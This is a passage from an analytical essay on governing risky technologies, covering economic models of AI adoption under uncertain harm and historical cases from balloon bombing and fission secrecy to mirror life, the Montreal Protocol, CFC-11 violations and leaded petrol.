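Early knowledge is worth more when a technology is hard to withdraw. But even if withdrawal cost nothing, the total would rise only to 6, well short of 16, because people can't undo the harm of the first period. They can shorten that harm by detecting it sooner. If monitoring revealed it halfway through the first period, deployment would be worth 11 − 0.2*K*, the same improvement as cutting the cost of withdrawal by 25. This supports Collingridge's emphasis on finding mistakes quickly.

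The example also supports Croy's objection. Reducing *K* from 40 to 10 is worth 4 here, because it makes an unattractive technology worth trying. If the probability of harm were 2 per cent, the same reduction would be worth 0.6. If it were 50 per cent, the reduction would be worth nothing, since a ban would be best at either value of *K*. So deciding how much to spend on flexibility requires at least a rough idea of the odds, which Collingridge thought unknowable.

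### Learning by waiting and learning by using

All this assumes that only use reveals the harm. If laboratory tests would reveal it during the first period without deployment, waiting would be worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, which is better than deploying at once, however easy withdrawal is.

Arrow and Fisher made a similar argument about wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A government can preserve land now and develop it later, but it can't restore wilderness once developers have built on it. If people will learn more about the value of the wilderness, preserving it for now deserves extra weight, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. In the example it is 8, because waiting without learning would be worth 0.

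Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a technology that could transform the whole economy, with generative AI in mind. Each sector of their model economy can keep an old technology or adopt a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new one may turn out to be disastrous, and some sectors that have adopted it would then be unable to switch back. In a version where it suits all sectors equally well, society should adopt it in a given sector when

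*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > *μλη* [*Q*ₒ/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − 1)*Q*ₙ/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)].

*Q*ₙ and *Q*ₒ are the productivity of the new and old technologies, and *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ are their growth rates. The left side is the extra output from switching now. On the right, *μ* is the current probability that the new technology is disastrous, *λ* is the rate at which a disaster would then arrive, and *η* is the chance that the sector couldn't switch back. The bracket is the lifetime loss from being stuck with the new technology, where *δ* is the damage relative to that technology's output and *ρ* is the discount rate.

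As years pass without a disaster, the estimated chance of one, *μ*, falls and more sectors should adopt the new technology. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 per cent chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years if one is coming, and a 50 per cent chance that a sector can't switch back to the old technology. The old technology grows at 2 per cent a year, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If no disaster occurs, *μ* would fall to about 8 per cent after 20 years and 3 per cent after 40. Full adoption should take around 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 per cent.

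A better technology should spread more slowly because its damage grows with its power, while a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. With a discount rate of 4 per cent, dividing by *ρ* − *g*ₙ multiplies one year's net damage by about 71 in the slower-growth case and by 500 in the faster one. The 60-year figure therefore depends heavily on a growth rate very close to the discount rate, and is better read as an illustration than a forecast.

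The model also assumes that a disaster would do more damage than the technology's output is worth. In sectors where it would do less, faster growth favours *faster* adoption. The model's planner is risk-neutral, and a more cautious one would presumably wait longer. Firms adopt too soon when they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use more heavily in sectors where the damage firms don't bear is largest, or temporarily barring the most dangerous sectors from adopting the technology. Either policy requires regulators to have some idea of where the damage would occur.

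Collingridge's dilemma depends most on the assumption that people learn as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) instead assumes that learning requires use. In its two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology, so people learn nothing by waiting. If adoption is reversible, it is best to adopt fully at once or not at all, and full adoption can be right even when the first period is likely to do more harm than good.

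If adoption is irreversible, a partial trial may be best. In the earlier example with a 15 per cent chance of harm, no possibility of withdrawal and Gans's assumption about learning, deploying fully at once is worth 2, and holding back for the first period is worth 1. Deploying to 57 per cent of the economy, and to the rest only if no harm appears, is worth about 3.4. A trial of this size has a fair chance of revealing the harm, and leaves 43 per cent of the economy unexposed if it does.

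Real technologies probably involve both kinds of learning. Some side effects take years to appear no matter how many people are exposed, and others are so rare that they appear only when millions are. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two in a model where a company scales up a technology and can't scale it back. The paper recommends a cap on how fast the company may expand, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. The company may know more than the regulator, and it gains more from success or suffers less from failure than the public does. So if it expands more slowly than the cap allows, it probably has a reason that the public would share.

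Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that such a cap gives the best guaranteed result, whatever the company privately knows and however much its interests differ from the public's in this way. It is also the only such policy that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. But the proof assumes that the regulator can always enforce the cap. That assumption is reasonable for a drug company that could lose its licence, but not for customs officers trying to slow the spread of PGP.

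### Designing technologies that others can check

Collingridge wanted technologies that people could correct. In *Governability-By-Design*, C.K. (2025) proposes the related aim of developing technologies in forms that outsiders can monitor. C.K.'s model is uranium. Weapons need much more highly enriched uranium than power stations do, so inspectors can measure how close a country's material is to military use. C.K. calls this a happy accident and asks whether developers could build such features into other technologies on purpose.

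The essay makes uranium-235 sound more central to nuclear weapons than it is. The first nuclear test and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium, which a country can make in a reactor without enriching uranium. Public-key cryptography does make forged certificates easy to detect, which is why C.K. also counts it as governable by design, but governments that wanted to limit who had encryption found it extremely hard to govern.

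Attempts to build control into a technology have had mixed results. The denatured fuel of 1946 didn't work as hoped, and few people wanted the Clipper chip. Converting research reactors to less enriched fuel has gone better. From the 1950s, the United States and the Soviet Union supplied dozens of countries with small reactors for research and training. Many came to use highly enriched uranium, which a thief could have put in a bomb without enriching it further. In 1978 the United States began a programme to switch them to fuel enriched to below 20 per cent.

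The difficulty was fitting enough uranium-235 into the same space. Fuel enriched to 19.75 per cent needs about 4.7 times as much uranium as fuel enriched to 93 per cent to contain the same amount of uranium-235, so engineers had to develop much denser fuels. More than 100 reactors and plants making medical isotopes have since converted or closed. Some of the most powerful reactors still use highly enriched fuel because no substitute is ready. Germany opened one such reactor near Munich in 2004 over American objections.

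These reactors were already entrenched when the programme began. Operators could convert them because they have to replace fuel anyway and could keep the building, most of the equipment and nearly all of their experiments. In terms of the two-period example, *K* was low for the one part that was dangerous. Even so, conversion has taken nearly fifty years and isn't finished.

C.K. raises the objection that anyone able to steer a technology could also stop it. Someone who could have persuaded the Manhattan Project to choose a material that was easier to monitor, for example, could also have persuaded it not to build a bomb. C.K. replies that developers who accept a governable design become part of the system that governs it, and that one such choice makes many later safeguards possible. C.K. concedes that developers might then capture their regulators, and that useful features are hard to predict.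 Enrichment plants turned out to be easy to watch from space, but the bomb's designers could hardly have planned for satellites, the first of which flew in 1957.

The objection seems wrong about how much power each task takes. Steering usually takes less power because developers keep most of what they want. A university that would fight to keep its reactor may accept new fuel if someone else pays for it and the experiments still work. But the objection is much stronger when the developer wants the dangerous feature, since a government seeking a bomb has little reason to choose a design that makes a bomb harder to build.

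Such a government may even find the safer design useful. Iran's research reactor in Tehran has run on fuel enriched to just under 20 per cent since the early 1990s. In 2010 Iran said it was enriching its own uranium to nearly 20 per cent because it needed more of that fuel. That level is much closer to weapons grade than it sounds.

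## When dangers were foreseen, did the warning lead to control?

Collingridge thought people rarely recognise a technology's dangers while the technology is still easy to change. The exceptions are a good test of what foresight can achieve. In six cases since 1899, people described a danger before the technology behind it was widely used, then tried to act on it.

### Bombs from balloons

In 1899 Tsar Nicholas II of Russia brought governments together at The Hague, where delegates banned three weapons from war. Trager lists them as poison gas, bullets that expand or flatten in the body, and bombs dropped from balloons. Aerial bombing hardly existed then. Austria had sent unmanned balloons carrying bombs towards Venice in 1849, with little effect, and nobody had yet flown an aeroplane.

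Russia wanted a permanent ban on dropping bombs from balloons. William Crozier, an American army captain, argued for a five-year ban instead. Nobody could aim a bomb from a drifting balloon, so the bomb might easily kill civilians, but he thought a better aircraft might one day hit the right target and shorten a war. The conference accepted his five-year limit.

By the time governments met to renew the ban in 1907, airships worked. France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia didn't sign. Britain, which had refused in 1899, was now behind in airships and signed. An Italian pilot dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane in November 1911, over what is now Libya, and air raids killed about 1,400 people in Britain during the First World War. The delegates of 1899 had correctly identified the danger twelve years early, but the ban lasted only until aircraft became useful weapons.

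### Szilard's secret

German chemists reported the splitting of uranium in January 1939. Leo Szilard saw that if each split released spare neutrons, a chain reaction and a bomb might follow. In February he wrote to the physicist Frédéric Joliot in Paris, suggesting that they not publish any such result. Physicists in New York and Paris soon detected the neutrons. Szilard and his friends persuaded a reluctant Enrico Fermi to hold back the American results, but Joliot refused. On 22 April his team published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per split (the true figure is about 2.5). Two days later Paul Harteck, a chemist in Hamburg, wrote to the German War Office about a possible new explosive.

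This is an example of the unilateralist's curse. Only a few laboratories could do the work, and nearly everyone Szilard approached in America agreed to stay quiet, but one refusal was enough to make the attempt at secrecy fail.

A second attempt, in 1940, went better because the war had started. Szilard talked Fermi out of publishing a measurement showing that graphite would work in a reactor. The physicist Gregory Breit then got American journals to hold back papers on fission. German physicists, relying on their own flawed measurement, rejected graphite and depended on scarce heavy water from Norway. Historians disagree about how much this set them back. The silence also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who wrote to Stalin in 1942 after noticing that the Americans had stopped publishing.

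Szilard wanted to keep the bomb from Germany, not to prevent it altogether. In August 1939, six years before Hiroshima, he helped write the letter in which Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of such a weapon. At most, the secrecy helped keep the bomb from Germany.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1973 American biologists first spliced DNA from one organism into another and grew the result in bacteria. In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would add genes from tumour viruses. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

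About 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and replaced the pause with graded precautions. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these into rules that set a level of laboratory safety for each type of experiment. Scientists who ignored the rules could lose their grants. The rules didn't bind private companies, but they mostly followed them.

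The historian Luis Campos called the Asilomar meeting "incredibly messy and human" in an interview for *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026). He disagrees with the common view that it was a model of scientists governing themselves. Nobel prizewinners argued on both sides, and nobody discussed the people the technology would affect. Campos says the participants began writing guidelines only after lawyers brought up liability.

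### Blinding lasers

In 1986, Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban on laser weapons that blind people, and the Red Cross then gathered eye doctors and military experts to study the weapons. These experts feared a cheap, portable weapon that could permanently blind a soldier a kilometre or more away.

A Chinese company was advertising a blinding laser weapon in 1995, and the US Army was developing its own. But the Pentagon gave up blinding lasers that September, and in October governments meeting in Vienna added a ban to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on especially cruel or indiscriminate arms. No army appears to have used them on any scale since.

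The ban covers only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, so armies gave up little. They kept their range finders, target markers and the "dazzlers" that blind people temporarily. The ban has no inspections, and it seems to work without them. An army that cheated would gain very little and would risk having its own pilots blinded in return.

### Autonomous weapons

Governments have also discussed weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision under the same convention, with much less success. Human Rights Watch called for a ban in 2012, citing predictions that such weapons were 20 to 30 years away, and talks began in Geneva in 2014. The Japan Times (2021) reported that, after eight years of work, the 2021 review conference ended without progress because the United States, Japan and others blocked binding rules. Trager notes that governments barely managed to agree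 on ten more days of discussion.

Talks on autonomous weapons seemed to make some progress in 2026. On 4 September a group of government experts agreed on elements for an instrument, "without prejudging its nature", as a United Nations meeting heard. On 29 October 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) had already reported why this might not be enough.

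The review conference ended in the early hours of 21 November. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Magnus Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, describes the last night. In the draft at about two in the morning, governments would still "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had gone. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) confirms that the conference ended with two more years of talks and no commitment to binding rules.

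Campaigners blame the convention's consensus rule, which lets any one country block a decision. The rule matters, but governments banned blinding lasers under it too. Trager's more convincing explanation is that powerful states expect autonomous weapons to become very useful, because they may hit targets precisely while keeping their operators safe. He adds that some states are unlikely to accept the intrusive monitoring a ban would need. An army could change a drone's software so that it no longer needs human approval for each strike, and an inspector looking at the drone would see no difference.

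Trager suggests copying the nuclear treaty instead, with a few states keeping the technology and offering security guarantees to those that give it up. That would have been easier before the weapons reached the battlefield. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) reports that armies are already deploying them, for example in Ukraine, though activists cited by ABC News say widespread use hasn't begun.

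### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves. All known organisms build their DNA from right-handed parts and their proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Evolution can't produce one, because it would have to flip every part at once, but a laboratory eventually might.

Chemists at Purdue University warned in 1992 that normal life would have no defence against a mirror organism, but hardly anyone pursued the warning. In February 2019, about 30 biologists and ethicists met to suggest projects for the US National Science Foundation and settled on mirror bacteria. John Glass, a builder of synthetic cells who attended, told Ornes that "everybody" thought the idea was cool and that no immunologist was there. The foundation awarded two grants totalling nearly $4 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's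 *Mirror Life*.

The biologist Kevin Esvelt began looking into the risks that same year, and in 2022 took his worries to David Relman, an expert on infectious disease. Relman hoped his colleagues would find a mistake, but none did. A larger group then spent months trying to disprove the idea that mirror cells would threaten all life. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to build mirror life themselves, published a warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues).

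The warning is unusually specific about how the harm would arise. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss a mirror bacterium or respond too weakly. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect it. It could still feed, since common bacteria such as *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no handedness. It might therefore spread through soil, crops, animals and people, and nobody could distribute a remedy through whole ecosystems. Adamala and colleagues thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. They asked funders to refuse such work and proposed measures to stop anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They also suggested monitoring sales of mirror DNA parts, so that regulators could intervene before anyone made a mirror bacterium.

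The response was quick. UNESCO recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and large science charities said they wouldn't fund research leading to them. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports no known projects to make a mirror organism. The Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) describes a new American policy that denies federal money to seven kinds of dangerous biology research, including work on mirror life. Offenders can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. But no government has yet banned mirror life research, and controlling privately funded work in the United States would take an act of Congress.

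That policy also shows how a broad rule can halt lower-risk research. Of 40 projects that officials suspended in 2025 as possibly dangerous, about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Huxiu quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter rules, as saying that the policy could be too lax or too strict.

Some scientists think the alarm is premature. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, says mirror organisms are far beyond present science. He wants to build mirror ribosomes, the machines that assemble proteins, because they could produce new drugs. Kate Adamala would stop at mirror ribosomes because she thinks the steps from there to an organism would be fairly easy. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist in Texas, argues in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that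 a mirror bacterium would compete badly and probably wouldn't survive well.

Researchers have given up little so far by not making mirror life, because a mirror organism has few uses that mirror molecules don't already offer. Restraint could become harder if a government decided that mirror life might work as a weapon. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, list this among the reasons someone might still try to create it. They want the United States to work with China early, to be open about research, and to promise never to make mirror life even if it suspects others of doing so. Collingridge's small steps would offer little protection, since the first mirror organism might already be impossible to contain.

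### Who wanted the technology?

| Case | The warning | Who could do it | Who paid | Did powerful actors want it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon bombs | Specific weapon, 12 years before aeroplanes dropped bombs | Several industrial states | Armies | Yes, once aircraft worked | Ban lapsed |
| Fission | Exact mechanism, six years before the bomb | A few laboratories | Universities, then governments | Yes | Some delay at most |
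| Recombinant DNA | Named experiments, within a year or so of the first success | Dozens of laboratories | Mostly public funders | Yes, but they could keep it | Precautions, later relaxed |
| Blinding lasers | Specific injury, before wide use | A few arms makers | Armies | Slightly | Ban has mostly held |
| Autonomous weapons | Broad category, years before use | Many states and firms | Armies and companies | Yes | No binding rules |
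| Mirror life | Exact mechanism, at least a decade ahead | A few laboratories | Mostly public funders and charities | Nobody known | No known projects, no law |

A specific warning helps people write a rule, but it doesn't make anyone obey it. Szilard's warning was about as exact as a warning can be, and his plan still failed, even though few actors were involved. Public funding helped in both biology cases because a funder can stop work without passing a law. It would have been no help in 1939, when Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent the radium for his experiment. It is also less useful for controlling weapons, since governments fund most of them.

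The explanation that best fits the results is whether powerful actors wanted what the rule would take away. Biologists and drug companies badly wanted recombinant DNA, but Asilomar only made them work more carefully. Armies wanted lasers, and the ban on blinding lasers let them keep nearly all the others. This explanation easily becomes circular, though, if we decide after a ban succeeds that nobody much wanted the weapon. The US Army did in fact want a blinding laser until the Pentagon changed its mind. A fairer test, which could have been applied in advance, is whether a ban would leave its members something nearly as good.

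Foresight may still have achieved something. Comparing these cases can't show how much warnings add, because every case began with one, but the history of mirror life can. In 2019, the people who might have built it were applying for grants. Five years later, many of them had turned against it, although the technology was still far off and there had been no accident. The main change was that somebody had worked out the danger in detail.

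### How often are warnings wrong?

Following every warning would be a bad policy if most were false. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the European Environment Agency in 2013, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms, cases in which a government was said to have regulated something harmless out of caution. They judged that only four were false alarms: an American swine flu scare in 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. In most of the others, the risk was real, the evidence was still unsettled, or no government had acted on the alarm.

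Hansen and Tickner's review is good evidence against the claim that governments constantly regulate imaginary risks. Critics of regulation had every reason to put forward their best examples, yet the review counted only four of 88 as false alarms. It is weak evidence about whether to believe the next warning, because it didn't measure the share of warnings that turn out false. To measure that, someone would have to list warnings as people made them and follow them all up. Hansen and Tickner set aside alarms that governments ignored, which probably include most of the false ones. They also didn't count unsettled cases as false, although some may prove to be.

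False alarms can do harm too. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and several hundred of them developed a paralysing illness. Other warnings were accurate but changed little, such as those about leaded petrol in the 1920s and gas centrifuges in 1960.

A warning about a future technology also depends on a forecast that the technology will work. Richard Albright (2002) checked 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had predicted in 1967 for the rest of the century. Fewer than half had arrived on time, but about 80 per cent of those in computing and communications had. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) found that forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 were quite accurate overall, and more accurate for information technology than for physical weapons. So a prediction about software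 may deserve more trust than one about a new kind of machine.

Both studies depend heavily on judges to decide whether loosely worded predictions came true. Luke Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed long-range forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy and found that most were too vague to score and few gave probabilities. Forecasters can also get the technology right but the date wrong. Autonomous weapons, for example, arrived well before the 20 to 30 years mentioned in 2012. Predicting that a technology will exist is also easier than predicting what harm it will do. Parson notes in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that formal attempts to assess a technology's effects in advance have rarely guided decisions as intended and have often become mere paperwork.

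### If nothing happened, was the danger real?

No epidemic has come from recombinant DNA. Either the precautions worked or there was never much to prevent, and Asilomar supports both readings.

Scientists held off on the riskiest experiments until they could do them in safer laboratories, with weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside. The case for these precautions is that they may have prevented an accident in 1975, and that the safety habits lasted and may have prevented others since.

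The counterargument is that later evidence made the original fears look exaggerated. The usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* turned out to be very hard to make dangerous. When NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria, the bacteria were far less infectious to mice than the virus was. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon decided he had been foolish to do so.

The absence of an accident can't settle whether the experiments were dangerous, because people learn less about the danger from a quiet period when precautions are more effective. Suppose there was a 50 per cent chance that the experiments were dangerous. If they were, the chance of an outbreak over some period was 80 per cent without precautions and 10 per cent with them. After a quiet period with precautions, the chance that the experiments were dangerous falls only to 47 per cent. Without precautions,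 it would fall to 17 per cent.

The period after the NIH relaxed its rules is much more informative. The NIH began loosening them in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. If a second quiet period followed without any precautions, the figure would drop from 47 to about 15 per cent. Real laboratories kept some precautions, so the drop should be smaller. Even so, decades of lightly regulated work are the best reason to think most of these experiments were never very dangerous.

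The general fear behind Asilomar was reasonable, even if many of the experiments it delayed were harmless. Asilomar's organisers left biological weapons off the agenda while the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, partly to exploit the new genetics. In 2001 Australian researchers who were trying to make mice infertile reported that adding one gene to mousepox had produced a virus that killed even some vaccinated mice.

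The case of blinding lasers is just as ambiguous, since armies may have obeyed the ban or found better uses for lasers. With mirror life, nobody can relax the rules to see what happens. Researchers can still test parts of the argument without building an organism, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules, and people on both sides of the dispute want such experiments. The experiments could show that immune systems cope better than Adamala and her colleagues fear, but researchers would learn much less from them about how a living mirror bacterium would fare in a field or a river.

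## What do CFCs and leaded petrol show about dangers and delay?

Biologists turned against mirror bacteria when nobody had built a business on them, but leaded petrol and CFCs each had a large industry by the time governments seriously restricted them. The two are useful to compare. Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors (GM), led the work that produced both. A few companies made each chemical in large plants, so governments knew where it came from. But people warned about leaded petrol before it went on sale, while CFCs seemed harmless for more than forty years.

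| | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | 1923 | About 1930 |
| First specific warning | 1922 | 1974 |
| First nationwide US limits | 1973 | 1978 |
| US ban, with some exemptions | 1 January 1996 | 1 January 1996 |
| End of nearly all permitted use worldwide | 2021, for road vehicles | 2010 |

The two American bans took effect on the same day, 22 years after the first warning about CFCs and 73 years after the first about leaded petrol.

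### A safe refrigerant

Refrigerators in the 1920s ran on gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a family if they leaked. In 1928 Midgley's team found that a CFC worked as well and was neither toxic nor flammable. Midgley demonstrated both properties in 1930 by inhaling the gas and blowing out a candle with it. Manufacturers later used CFCs in spray cans, air conditioners and insulating foam, and to clean circuit boards.

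The stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also let them drift intact into the stratosphere. In June 1974 the chemists Molina and Rowland worked out that ultraviolet light there would break them apart and release chlorine, which destroys ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Destroying ozone leaves the chlorine atom unchanged, so a single atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and more people get skin cancer. This mechanism of harm was new, and Parson thinks societies are slow to handle new mechanisms.

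The warning came too late to count as foresight but early relative to the harm, since nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. DuPont, the largest producer, disputed the theory and promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they were dangerous. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, which was fairly easy because pumps and other propellants were cheap, but other uses kept growing. Around 1980, when further regulation looked unlikely, DuPont largely stopped looking for substitutes.

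In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* (Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara, 2020) describes this "hole" as far worse than anyone had forecast. Governments had signed a convention in Vienna in March 1985, but it committed them to little beyond cooperation. In September 1987 they agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which would halve the use of the main CFCs by 1999. Scientists still disagreed about what had caused the hole, and the research flights that did most to settle the question were taking place that month.

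### Why late control worked

Solomon and colleagues list several explanations for the treaty's success, including the manageable number of sources, profitable alternatives and aid to poorer countries. These probably worked together.

DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. Governments could reduce CFC use among hundreds of millions of people by limiting what a few companies produced and traded, without inspecting individual households.

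Those companies were also well placed to make the replacements. In 1986 DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market for them. The substitutes would cost more than CFCs, so few customers would buy them voluntarily, but a worldwide limit on CFCs would force everyone to switch. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue. In March 1988, after a large scientific review linked CFCs to ozone loss, the company announced it would stop making them. Electronics firms found they could clean many circuit boards with water or citrus-based solvents, or redesign the process so that no cleaning was needed.

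The treaty also made it costly to stay out. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later had to stop buying products that contained them, such as refrigerators, so each new member shrank the market open to non-members. South Korea, a large exporter of electronics, joined in 1992. It's hard to measure how much the trade rules contributed, because nearly every country joined and members rarely had to apply them.

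China and India expected to sell many more refrigerators and at first refused to join the Montreal Protocol. In 1990 governments set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays poorer countries the extra cost of switching away from CFCs. Those countries also got ten more years to comply. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund still operates, and the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, reports that members agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for the next three years.

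The Montreal Protocol's original target of halving CFC use would not have saved the ozone layer. But a two-thirds vote of its members can speed up cuts in chemicals the treaty already covers, and the decision binds every member. By contrast, one country can block the talks on autonomous weapons. In 1990 the protocol's members agreed to phase out CFCs completely. By 2009, according to Solomon and colleagues, governments had phased out 98 per cent of the chemicals the treaty covered.

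### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

The ban on CFC-11, used mainly in insulating foam, covered almost every use worldwide from 2010. Its concentration in the air should then have fallen steadily. But *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) recounts that the fall slowed after 2013 because emissions were rising. Stephen Montzka, an atmospheric chemist at the American agency NOAA, and his colleagues first reported this in May 2018, though no government had declared any new production.

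Monitoring stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan provided the best clue. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* reports that they recorded spikes of CFC-11 when polluted air passed over them, and that these spikes grew after 2012. Stations outside Asia recorded nothing similar. In Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, the researchers explain that they then used weather models to work out where the polluted air had come from. They concluded that eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year more than before, mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. Campaigners and journalists had meanwhile found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

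Montzka told Inside Climate News that he and his colleagues had "raised a red flag" about the rise in CFC-11 emissions (*A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise*). China responded to the international outcry with new inspections, according to Axios' *Abrupt turnaround* (2021). Worldwide emissions fell from an average of 69,000 tonnes a year in 2014–18 to 52,000 in 2019, Science News reported. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021) reports that emissions from eastern China fell to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, no higher than before the rise.

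Outsiders detected the violation, and it largely stopped, without any treaty inspectors. They could detect it because CFC-11 lasts for about fifty years in air that every country shares. Outsiders would have much less to measure if a country hid a centrifuge plant.

Even so, scientists took about five years to detect the increase in emissions, and they needed two downwind stations to locate the source. Eastern China accounted for only 40 to 60 per cent of the increase, and nobody has firmly located the rest. Emissions also understate production, because foam releases its gas over decades. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* estimates that ten years of such production would delay the end of the ozone hole by a few years, but this estimate is very uncertain.

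Solomon and colleagues wanted to make atmospheric monitoring an official part of the treaty, which relies on members to report their own violations. In November 2026, members discussed new stations, mainly for the Global South, but couldn't agree on how to run them. The existing network is shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

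### When will the ozone layer recover?

According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 international assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of this year. In November NOAA (2026) reported that the ozone layer was still on track to recover later this century.

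The size of the ozone hole in any one year depends heavily on the weather. The 2025 hole was among the smallest in decades, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years because the winds that trap cold air over Antarctica were unusually strong. A NASA researcher estimated that the 2026 hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the air still contained as much ozone-destroying gas as in 2000.

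One threat to recovery is a legal exemption for ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material ("feedstock") for other products. The treaty doesn't limit this use because experts in the 1990s expected only about 0.5 per cent of the chemicals to leak. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) puts the figure at about 3.6 per cent, and finds that feedstock use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. If leaks continue at that rate, chlorine and bromine over the middle latitudes will return to their 1980 level in about 2073 instead of 2066. A treaty meeting in November 2025 postponed a decision on feedstocks, according to IISD, a think tank that follows the talks.

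Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced many CFCs without harming ozone but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to cut them too. Manufacturers make some of the newest replacements from carbon tetrachloride, which destroys ozone when it leaks.

### Lead in every tank

In December 1921 Midgley found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from "knocking", which happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment. GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to sell it, and DuPont manufactured much of it.

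Physicians had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In October 1922 William Mansfield Clark, a chemist at the US Public Health Service, warned colleagues that lead dust from exhausts could become a serious danger along busy roads. The Surgeon General asked DuPont about this risk. Midgley replied that the average street would probably be free of dangerous amounts, but admitted that nobody had collected any data. Soon afterwards he took several weeks off to recover from lead poisoning.

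In October 1924, five workers died and about 35 others went to hospital after making the additive at Standard Oil's refinery in Bayway, New Jersey. Some hallucinated so violently that staff put them in straitjackets. New York City and several other places banned leaded petrol. Midgley tried to reassure reporters by washing his hands in the additive. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed, a problem that Collingridge described in general terms 55 years later.

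The Surgeon General held a public conference in May 1925, and Ethyl suspended sales. An Ethyl executive called the additive an apparent "gift of God". Alice Hamilton, a Harvard expert on industrial poisons, doubted that anyone could make leaded petrol safe. A committee of seven experts then spent about seven months studying 252 men in Ohio, mainly drivers and garage workers. In January 1926 it reported no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that harm might appear after longer and wider use and urged the government to keep investigating. The government left most of that research to the industry, and sales resumed.

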